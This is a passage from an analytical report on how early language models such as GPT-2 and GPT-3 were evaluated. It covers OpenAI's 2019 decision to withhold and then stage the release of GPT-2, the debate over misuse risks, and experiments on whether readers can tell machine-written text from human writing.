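These results, including the "TL;DR" summaries that barely beat random sentences, are poor for a working product. Radford and colleagues wrote that for practical purposes GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able". They added that zero-shot scores were only a baseline, and that nobody knew how much fine-tuning could improve them.

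GPT-3 surpassed these scores a year later, reaching 76.2% on LAMBADA and 81.5 F1 on CoQA with no examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues also addressed the last-word problem by presenting the LAMBADA passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and including several completed ones in the prompt, so that GPT-3 could infer that exactly one word was missing. Accuracy rose to 86.4%. With only one completed example, it was 72.5%, lower than with none.

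That 14-point range comes from a single model with fixed parameters, so a low score may mean only that the prompt was poor. Differences in prompts also make some comparisons between models misleading. GPT-2 scored 4.1% on Natural Questions with a prompt that contained example pairs, as its translation prompt did. The fair comparison is therefore with GPT-3's few-shot score of 29.9%, not its zero-shot score of 14.6%.

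### Contamination

When a model is trained on millions of web pages, its training data may include test items. This problem is called contamination, and it means a high score may reflect memorization instead of skill.

After training GPT-2, Radford and colleagues checked how much its training data, WebText, overlapped with the test sets. They measured the share of eight-word runs in each test set that also appeared in WebText, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The average for the common language-modelling tests was 3.2%. The same test sets had a higher average overlap with their own official training sets, 5.9%, so GPT-2 had no special advantage over models trained on those sets. Removing every LAMBADA passage with any overlap raised perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in WebText, though none of the questions were, and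 Radford and colleagues estimated that the overlap raised the overall F1 score by 0.5 to 1 point.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlaps between the training data and the tests before training GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect of the remaining overlaps. For each test, they made a "clean" version without any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and full versions. The method flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed.

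GPT-3's training data contained nearly all of the Children's Book Test and of four tests drawn from Wikipedia, so Brown and colleagues did not report results on them. Penn Treebank remained usable because it predates the modern internet. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2.

Results on the clean versions are reassuring but don't rule out memorisation, because the items left after filtering may be easier or harder than those removed. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean version. A model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove this, so they marked the score with an asterisk. The filter also misses paraphrases, because it only matches runs of words.

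Contamination matters a great deal when testing whether a model can handle something new, but less when assessing its potential for misuse. A model that had learned the style of ten thousand kettle reviews would have an unfair advantage in a test of generalisation, but it would also be better at writing fake kettle reviews.

### Predicting, doing and writing

Predicting text well, performing tasks, and writing something that serves a purpose are separate abilities, so a model that has one may lack another. GPT-2 set records for prediction and could write the unicorn story, but it got 96% of factual questions wrong.

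Evidence from much stronger models separates prediction from task performance more clearly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of how well its base models predict text, and proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The figures are log-perplexities, the averages before taking the exponential (1.386 in the three-token example), and the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

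Language models can become more capable without getting much better at predicting text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came from training after the base model was finished. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predict text about equally well but have overall capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at prediction but scored only 137, below o3's 149.

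Perplexity measures the base model, before the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Ivanov tried to estimate how much this leaves out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same base-model perplexity became more capable over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading commercial models, but if it does, perplexity misses about half of recent progress.

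The misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019 depends on whether a model can write a passage that serves the misuser's purpose. Fake reviews require no French or trivia, and a false news story does not need correct facts, although a reader might well notice a claim that California is larger than Alaska. Low task scores were therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe. Its prediction records were equally weak evidence that it was dangerous, because the repetitive loops reported by Holtzman and colleagues had far lower perplexity than human writing.

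Task scores matter more when misuse requires more than generating a single passage. A model used for fraud has to understand the victim's replies, and an influence operation aimed at another country may need good translation.

The closest thing to a direct measurement in 2019 was OpenAI's estimate that about half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics were reasonable. If attempts succeed independently, three attempts would give at least one reasonable sample 87.5% of the time. But a person would have to read the samples to find it, and rejected samples had faults such as fires burning under water or sudden changes of topic. The announcement does not define "reasonable" or give the number of samples behind the estimate, and OpenAI chose the published examples by hand. The estimate is a rough impression from people who knew the model well. I would still give it more weight than any of the benchmark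 scores, because it concerns the kind of output that someone misusing the model would want.

### How researchers judge writing now

Perplexity has lasted best of the 2019 measures, and developers now measure it on private text that is less likely to be in training data. LAMBADA and CoQA can still distinguish between small models, but strong models have little room to improve on them. When given examples, GPT-3 scored within four points of people on CoQA in 2020.

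These tests do not measure the quality of a page of prose. A review or a story has no single correct version, so researchers usually have a judge choose the better of two versions or score each one against a list of criteria.

The best-known comparison is Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It turns the votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall text ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, the same as its older Claude Opus 4.6. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1488.

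These gaps are small. On the standard Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would choose Gemini 4 Carbon over Kimi K3 about 56% of the time. Which of the top twenty or so models is available may hardly matter to someone who wants to misuse one and only needs text that people find acceptable. However, the ranking covers all kinds of requests, and IT之家 cautions that votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure absolute ability. Voters may also favor an answer they enjoy without checking whether it is true.

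Writing benchmarks are more specialised. LitBench uses stories from Reddit and measures their quality by readers' votes. Its test set contains 2,480 comparisons, in which a model usually has to pick the story that people preferred, so it tests the ability to judge writing more than the ability to write. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training models to make these judgements, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce any bias towards the story shown first. Upvotes are a crude measure of quality, since a story may get more of them because it was posted earlier.

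According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional writing evaluators for WritingPreferenceBench spent eight hours learning to apply the same standards, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The paired texts are similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors, so they should differ only in writing quality. Besides fiction and poetry, they include promotional writing and functional documents, which are closer to what a spammer would want.

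Expert readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to score stories against the criteria of the Creative Writing v3 benchmark. For a second test, it used a model trained to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit.

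Model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong about what people like, and adding more judges would not fix a bias that they share. In *HoWToBench* (2026), scores from different model judges correlated with each other at above 0.5, but those from two judges, in the GLM and GPT families, correlated very poorly with human experts' scores. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.67.

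*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language model systematically favoured machine-written stories when rating creativity. People and the model both rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who or what had written them, and the model's ratings differed significantly from people's on all 11. On some aspects, the model gave every machine-written story the same score, even when the stories came from different models, so those scores could not be used to rank the models that wrote them.

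*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) suggests that the further training that turns a base model into a chat model makes its writing more predictable, but barely increases its preference for predictable prose when it acts as a judge. The predictability of chat models' prose therefore cannot fully explain the bias of model judges.

Creative writing scores would be a poor guide to misuse even if the judging were perfect. Many harmful texts need no literary merit. A fake kettle review, for example, works best when it looks ordinary, and a judge looking for originality would mark it down. To find out whether a text deceives or persuades people, researchers have to test it on readers.

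## The argument for withholding GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a paper about it, along with the smallest of its four versions and the code for generating text from a prompt. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the training dataset, WebText. OpenAI said it was worried about language models "being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The four uses it feared were misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing.

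AI laboratories had kept work to themselves before, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the GPT-2 decision was new in two ways. He said that same day, on the 80,000 Hours podcast *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, that the company had withheld a model explicitly because of possible misuse and had said so publicly to start a debate. A week later, Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described the decision as the first known case of a major research group giving safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

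OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for a release.

### Four releases in nine months

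OpenAI eventually published all four versions from smallest to largest, with time between releases to look for harm. In May 2019 it named this approach "staged release." The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts, which are slightly higher than those in its first announcement.

| 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and the code for generating text |
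| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and part of WebText |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Software for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

Staged release depends on the smaller versions previewing the larger ones. Larger versions write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI could watch what people did with one version before deciding whether to release the next. When it released the second version in May, it considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It also considered signs of actual misuse and the demand for legitimate uses.

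Staged release works well if misuse grows gradually with model size, but badly if misuse only becomes worthwhile once a model writes usable text nearly every time, because several harmless releases could then precede a harmful one. OpenAI also couldn't take a release back, since anyone who had downloaded the parameters could keep them.

OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research groups to learn about them before the public had access. Cornell University studied whether the models' text could fool readers, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text. Solaiman and colleagues report that the agreements with these groups took extensive negotiation, and that each extra partner made a leak more likely.

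### "Too dangerous to release"

The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, although many people remember the company describing the model that way. *Wired* ran the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told its readers to "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the "too dangerous" headline overwrought.

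In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell explained that they were not highly confident that GPT-2's good uses would outweigh its bad ones. OpenAI's position was more cautious than the headline's claim, which a harmless release would refute. Someone could hold OpenAI's position while thinking that the model would probably do no harm.

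OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts that the company briefed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement. OpenAI also let reporters try the model when most researchers could not. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, compared the company to a lawnmower maker whose publicity leads with the fact that its mower leaks a little oil. He knew that journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped a concrete case would improve the discussion. Much of the coverage reported the danger without mentioning the uncertainty about it.

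### The case in five premises

The five premises below are this report's reconstruction of what OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 had to assume. OpenAI did not set out that case as a formal argument.

1. Readers take GPT-2's text for human writing and find it credible.
2. Such text can mislead or persuade them.
3. It makes deception cheaper, because the work of writing had been a real limit.
4. Malicious actors will adopt it.
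5. Holding the model back buys time that is worth more than the delay costs.

The conclusion is that OpenAI should hold the full model back for now. To see that it needs all five premises, suppose that one is false and the others are true:

- If everyone can tell that a machine wrote a fake review, the review is cheap but useless.
- If readers believe a false story but it changes nothing they think or do, it has done little damage.
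- If a propaganda office already has more writers than it can use, and is short of convincing accounts instead, free text hardly helps it.
- If fraudsters are content with their old templates, the danger remains hypothetical.
- If another group is about to publish an equally good model, withholding this one achieves almost nothing.

OpenAI's concern about abusive posts is a partial exception, because it doesn't depend on fooling anyone. A flood of insults can hurt somebody who knows that a machine wrote them.

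An argument with this many steps can easily fail even when each step is likely. If each of the four premises about the danger independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Withholding could still be sensible if the harm it would prevent, should the danger be real, is more than about 2.4 times the harm the delay would cause (1 ÷ 0.41). OpenAI could therefore doubt that GPT-2 was dangerous and still have a good reason to withhold it. The premises are not actually independent, because text that persuades people is also more likely to attract malicious users. This raises the chance that all four are true.

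A separate argument did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. OpenAI expected to face harder decisions about later models and wanted the field to practise. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, called it "a good toy example" for building up expectations before the stakes rose. Some practice followed in early March, when guests at a dinner that OpenAI hosted with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and other organisations, played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and debated whether to publish its research. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the exercise in *When is it appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research*.

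Withholding GPT-2 as practice for future cases may lead people to take the next warning less seriously if they come to see the first as a false alarm.

### Would readers believe the text?

Hugh Zhang, an editor at *The Gradient*, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that GPT-2's writing was not good enough to be dangerous. He pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the best of several outputs and a forgiving prompt, since a senseless sentence can seem to belong in a story about unicorns that speak English. Much simpler programs had already produced postmodern essays and mathematics papers that looked right at a glance but meant nothing. He concluded that a malicious person could not directly use any of the samples OpenAI had shown.

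Zhang had to weaken this argument because he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI told him about the mistake, Zhang added a correction saying that the real samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

Zelikman replied that Zhang had set the bar too high. False news stories were already spreading without being consistent or convincing, since they only had to repeat roughly what the headline said. He worried more about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause or company. That takes many short comments, and a two-sentence comment leaves little room for a contradiction like the unicorns' four horns. This is a good reply for comments and reviews, but it is less convincing for long news reports, where readers have more chances to notice a mistake.

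### Would it mislead anyone?

Zhang also argued that people would soon learn not to be fooled. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about Photoshop gives people some protection against faked photographs, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout. Stalin could remove his enemies from historical pictures because few people knew it was possible. Photoshop later let high school students do the same, and thirty years on, Zhang wrote, society was relatively unscathed. He thought the best defence against GPT-2 was likewise for as many people as possible to see what it could do.

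Zelikman answered that text is different because people tell each other most things in words, and use pictures mainly to reinforce what they say. He considered several ways of adapting to an internet full of generated text. Websites could verify every user, but that would threaten anonymity. People could rely on networks of trusted acquaintances, but this would create echo chambers and wouldn't work on a public forum. They could write longer and more complex posts, but few people want to write an essay every time they comment, and a better model would soon be able to write such posts too.

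The comparison with Photoshop is weakest for astroturfing. A reader who knows that some of five hundred comments are fake may still not know which ones, and a reader who ignores them all also ignores the real commenters. If Zhang is right that awareness protects people, OpenAI's announcement and samples had already provided some of that protection. The company wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online. Zhang could reply that work built on an open model reaches people who never read a research blog.

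### Was writing the hard part?

OpenAI stated in its announcement that GPT-2 and similar tools for images, audio and video were reducing the cost of disinformation, but it gave no figures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that the company had published a list of bullet points instead of a rigorous risk assessment.

The work of writing may never have held deceivers back. Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that disinformation campaigns had already damaged democracy without such a tool. Howard meant this as a reason for concern, but it also suggests that human writers were cheap enough for these campaigns. The technology was also not entirely new. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote on his blog *Approximately Correct*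 that he had trained a neural network in 2015 to fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer.

Zelikman's best evidence for withholding GPT-2 came from the dispute over net neutrality in the United States. Somebody had sent the Federal Communications Commission large numbers of fake comments in favour of ending the policy, which were easy to recognise because nearly all of them followed the same formats. Astroturfers could avoid this by paying people to write varied text, but that was slow and expensive. GPT-2 seemed likely to let them produce varied text cheaply. Brundage made the related point on the podcast that the model could produce coherent samples at a superhuman rate.

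On Zelikman's account, the effort of writing many *different* texts limited deception, which makes the premise more precise. This limit applies to comments, reviews and personalised fraud, but hardly to a single false news story, which one person can write in an afternoon.

By November 2019, OpenAI had moved somewhat closer to the doubters' view. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the big platforms fight abuse largely by using information other than the text, such as when posts are made and how many accounts share an IP address. This partly reassured them, because it implied that better text generation alone would not make large-scale abuse possible.

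### Who would use it?

Zelikman, who argued for withholding GPT-2, conceded that the governments and large corporations that could gain the most from such a model could afford to build one themselves. This suggests a difficulty for anyone who defends withholding, because the people best able to exploit the model did not need OpenAI's copy, and many of those who did need it would not have known how to use it.

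Solaiman and colleagues divide malicious actors into three groups. The least capable have few skills and resources, and may have an ideological motive or just be curious. The most capable are "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, some of them state-sponsored. In the middle are people with moderate programming skills who are willing to build something like a spam tool. They could not easily have trained GPT-2, but they could connect a finished copy to a set of forum accounts. Easier software might later let unskilled people do the same. OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle groups.

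In February 2019, though, the premise was a forecast, and experts disagreed about it. Howard was sure that people would use the technology maliciously. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks". OpenAI monitored online forums over the following months and found some discussion of misuse but little sign that people were acting on it.

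### Was the delay worth its cost?

The fiercest arguments in 2019 were about this premise. Critics said that withholding GPT-2 would not stop anyone dangerous and would harm research.

Howard estimated that renting the hardware to train a copy of GPT-2 would cost roughly $50,000. OpenAI had trained its previous model, GPT, on 8 GPUs (chips used to train neural networks) for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed a copy would need 80 GPUs, or ten servers with 8 each. Each server rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Trial and error might double the total. A more patient group could buy 8 GPUs and run them for ten months for about $20,000.

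He concluded that OpenAI had probably gained at least a couple of months. Lipton thought that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced a similar advance within a month or two. Zelikman, who supported withholding, expected a copy to be online within a few months. The two sides expected roughly the same delay but disagreed about how valuable it was.

Students and small organisations cannot easily pay $100,000, but a foreign government trying to influence an election can, and Howard considered such interference the most likely serious misuse. In a panel discussion with Askell and Brundage, which TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019) introduces, Anandkumar likewise argued that withholding hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups, who could work from OpenAI's paper and blog post. She had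 already written on her blog that OpenAI was using its influence to "make ML research more closed and inaccessible", a remark The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) reproduces from *The Verge*. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" because it slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run.

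Others worried about the precedent. Zhang feared that laboratories would copy OpenAI and end a culture in which researchers could build on each other's work almost immediately. The EFF expected private companies, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, to treat the decision as permission to publish less.

In OpenAI's defence, Howard compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. He wrote that people seldom take a warning seriously until they have seen the thing itself, so a gap between demonstration and release could be useful. EFF rejected a similar comparison that OpenAI had made with the phrase "responsible disclosure". Security researchers who follow that practice keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, then publish it. No one could issue a similar fix to stop the public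 from believing false news, and OpenAI had given no date for publication.

EFF was right that there was nothing to patch. Howard's weaker point still holds, because platforms and researchers can use a delay to prepare even without a patch. But they need to study the model to prepare for it, and Howard admitted that the only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation. A delay that also keeps the model from defenders loses much of its value. Howard ended his essay undecided, writing "Frankly, I don't know." Within a week, he had told Axios that OpenAI did the right thing, though it could have communicated better.

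The measures OpenAI announced in May addressed part of this problem. Researchers got about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, enough to work on detection without the largest model, and selected partners got the model itself. A few months later, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credited OpenAI's sharing with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives to large institutions. Students outside the partner groups still had to wait. In February, Zhang had proposed the simpler solution of committing to a release date in the near future if OpenAI really thought a delay was necessary. A fixed date would also have answered EFF's complaint, but if the smaller versions had caused serious harm, OpenAI would have had to either release on schedule anyway or break its promise.

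Some critics, including François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software, called the decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Lipton thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work and that OpenAI often used its blog to draw attention to immature research, though he allowed that its concern might have been genuine. Howard thought the academics who were unimpressed by GPT-2 had missed the point, since showing that something can be done is often the most important step in developing a technology.

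OpenAI's motives do not affect whether the five premises are true, since a company can seek publicity with an accurate warning. The hype does count against the decision, because frightening headlines left the public with a less accurate idea of what GPT-2 could do.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, as Synced (2019) reported. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, gives five findings from the previous nine months:

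- People found GPT-2's text convincing.
- Extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda.
- Detecting its output was difficult.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".
- Researchers needed standards for studying bias in language models.

Only the finding about misuse directly favours release, and most of the others read like reasons for caution. But the case for release mostly concerned what the full model would add to the version that was already public. In a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the public version, and OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release. It also expected the full model to help researchers working on detection. Other groups had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release.

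Solaiman and colleagues add that secrecy was no longer workable, since OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and motivated people could reproduce it. They also list legitimate uses that had appeared in the meantime, including correcting grammar and completing code.

OpenAI had come to think that less skilled malicious actors were a less immediate threat than it had believed in February, and that more delay would achieve little. It had not decided that readers would recognize GPT-2's text as machine-written.

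However, comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a large overall change, because each step may look small. A developer that always reasons this way may never find a point at which to stop. The credibility scores do not show this happening with GPT-2, since the last step was the smallest, but it could happen with a series of more capable models.

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, looks back on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. He compares the decision to trading on a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

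### What would test each premise

Clark's comparison separates the question of whether the premises were true of GPT-2 in 2019 from whether they are true of the chat models of 2026. Evidence about one may not settle the other. The table lists what researchers would have to look for in either case.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Readers find the text credible | Tests in which people judge human and generated text without knowing which is which |
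| It can mislead or persuade | Experiments that compare people's beliefs or actions after reading generated text, human-written text or neither |
| It makes deception cheaper | The share of a real campaign's budget that goes on writing, and the time needed to produce usable text with and without a model |
| Malicious actors will adopt it | Cases that platforms, developers or police trace to language models, and how much those operations gained from them |
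| The delay is worth its cost | How soon others published an equivalent model, what defenders did in the meantime and what research was lost |

If researchers show people only the best of twenty samples, their test measures the model together with the person who chose the sample. Such a test may fairly represent a small propaganda team, but not an automated spam campaign. A persuasion experiment also needs human-written text for comparison, because a persuasive generated article adds little to the danger if an ordinary propagandist's article is just as persuasive.

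Adoption is easier to confirm than to rule out, because careful users may go undetected and the best-funded groups are the hardest to observe. The value of delay is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February 2019. The release dates of rival models put an upper limit on how much time OpenAI could have gained, but the value of that time depends on whether anyone used it to prepare.

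## Whether readers can tell generated text from human text

The first premise of the case for withholding GPT-2 was that readers would take its text for human writing and find it credible. These are two separate claims, and people often confuse them with two others, that the text is accurate and that it is persuasive. A text passes as human if readers think a person wrote it, and it is credible if they believe its content. It is accurate if its claims are true, whether or not readers believe them. It is persuasive if readers change an opinion or do something because of it.

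An experiment on tweets separates these properties well. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected 220 tweets about subjects such as vaccines, 5G and the flat Earth. Half came from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, and half of each group were false. They asked 697 people whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it. The table converts the paper's scores into shares of answers.

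| Tweets | "A person wrote this" | "This is true" |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 67% | 72% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 66% | 84% |
| False, by a Twitter user | 60% | 8% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 60% | 11% |

Readers judged GPT-3's tweets to be human-written about as often as tweets written by people, within about a percentage point. Few readers believed the false tweets from either source, though GPT-3's fooled slightly more of them (11% against 8%, a small but statistically reliable difference). Readers also found GPT-3's true tweets more believable than the human ones, perhaps because they were easier to understand.

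Falsehoods were easy to catch in this test because participants were told to look for them and many of the claims were famous myths. Spitale and colleagues had also excluded tweets in which GPT-3 didn't write what they asked for, including 22 of its 102 attempts at false ones. Still, the result shows that the common inference from "readers can't identify a machine's text" to "readers will believe it" is unsound.

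### The GPT-3 news experiment

In 2020, Brown and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether generated news passes as human. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each headline, with three older news stories in the prompt. For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz that mixed the original articles with the model's. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses.

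A score near 50%, the level expected from guessing, could mean that the generated articles were indistinguishable from human ones or that participants clicked through the quiz without reading. Brown and colleagues therefore gave another group deliberately bad articles, written by a small model with no news stories in its prompt and extra randomness in its sampling. That group scored 86%, so people recruited in this way evidently did read the articles and could recognise machine-written text when it contained clues.

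Participants' accuracy at telling generated articles from human-written ones was 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3, which is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. It was 62% for the two versions closest in size to the full GPT-2, and 52% for the largest version, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%. Participants spent longer on articles from larger models, so boredom doesn't explain the decline.

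Brown and colleagues also tested longer articles, which should give a model more chances to make mistakes. They used 12 Reuters stories and generated articles of about 500 words. Readers were 88% accurate on the deliberately bad control and 52% accurate on GPT-3, the same as for shorter GPT-3 articles.

Accuracy varied a lot between articles. For one generated story, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of the answers were right. Guessing would have given about 50%, so readers had noticed something about the article and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

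### GPT-2 itself, and an attempt to train readers

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell human text from text generated by the full version of GPT-2 or by GPT-3. Each of 780 participants read five passages of one type (stories, local news or recipes) and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 test and 49.9% of the time in the GPT-3 test.

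Readers who knew that some of the news articles were fake did only slightly better than chance against GPT-2. They recognised 47% of its articles as machine-written, but also mislabelled roughly a third of the real ones. The test helped GPT-2 by including three human-written examples in its prompts and ending the passages soon after 100 words.

The reasons readers gave for their judgments suggest why they did badly. Nearly half concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, which these models handled well, and only a quarter concerned content. Readers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a person or a machine. One reader thought a human had written GPT-3's story about a pirate because the pirate wanted to be at home with his wife and son, which the reader believed a machine wouldn't understand.

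Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new participants. Accuracy at telling GPT-3 text from human text was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after practice on three examples with the answers explained, and 53% after comparing human and generated passages side by side. Only the practice examples made a statistically significant difference, and only when results for stories, news and recipes were combined. Training did change what people paid attention to, doubling the share of their reasons that were about content, but it improved their accuracy only slightly.

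More thorough preparation may work better. Solaiman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ippolito and others in which paid online workers performed at about chance, while university students who had first gone through several examples as a group did much better. Clark and colleagues give the trained group's accuracy as 71.4% when the generated text came from the second-largest GPT-2 model. The students may have differed from the online workers in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

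### Whether readers believed GPT-2

The premise also depends on credibility, and the main evidence on this comes from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. In their first study, reported by Solaiman and colleagues, they gave three versions of GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Each version wrote 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to the real article.

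Discarding at least 16 stories out of 20 gave GPT-2 a large advantage, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without hand-picking. They took 300 stories from each version and used a program to remove stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

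The smallest of the three versions averaged 6.07, and the larger two averaged 6.72 and 6.91, the scores OpenAI cited when it released the full model. A 6.91 means that readers gave the largest version's stories an average of almost 3 out of 4 on each question. That is respectable for unedited output, but the follow-up included no human-written article for comparison, and every story continued the same opening sentence.

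Readers often noticed that something was wrong. Many wrote that they couldn't follow the story's logic. One complained that an article had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars, and another that it had left the United States out of the UN Security Council. But other readers who noticed inaccuracies or missing sources explained them away because the story as a whole sounded plausible. Accuracy varied more with model size than believability did, but it mattered less to readers' overall judgment, which helps explain why a much larger GPT-2 was only slightly more credible. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain likewise describe readers who notice errors of grammar or fact and still conclude that a story is authentic.

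This counts against Hugh Zhang's argument that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be dangerous. GPT-2 did write badly, but readers judged the story less harshly for it than he expected.

Several readers suspected that the story was "fake news", but none said that the author might not be human. In 2019, it probably didn't occur to most people that a program could have written it.

Credibility also depends on the reader's politics. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage prompted GPT-2 with articles on immigration from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Democrats found the Huffington Post story the most credible and Republicans the Fox one, although nobody had told them the sources. None of the stories changed their attitudes to immigration, and the researchers warn against equating credibility with persuasion.

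### Conversation

Generated articles should be harder to identify than a machine in a Turing test, because readers can't ask an article questions. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner before deciding whether it is a person or a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge talk with one partner for five minutes. Judges decided that GPT-4 was human 54% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 67% for actual people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

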